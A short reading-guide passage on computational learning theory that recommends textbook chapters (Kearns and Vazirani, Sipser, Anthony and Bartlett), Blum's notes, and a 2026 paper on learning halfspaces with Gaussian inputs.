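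The next chapters to read are 1, 5 and 6 of Kearns and Vazirani. Shalizi found the book the easiest introduction to the field, but warns that it requires a good undergraduate course in the analysis of algorithms. Readers new to NP-completeness should first read about it in a book on the theory of computation, such as Michael Sipser's. After that, Blum's notes take little more than an hour to read, and Anthony and Bartlett's chapters 22 to 25 can be followed without the first 21, except for a few sample bounds that readers can take on trust.

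Huang and Juba's 2026 paper on halfspaces with Gaussian inputs is a good first research paper to read after the textbooks. Its main proof assumes that continuous LWE is hard and otherwise needs little more than a Fourier series.
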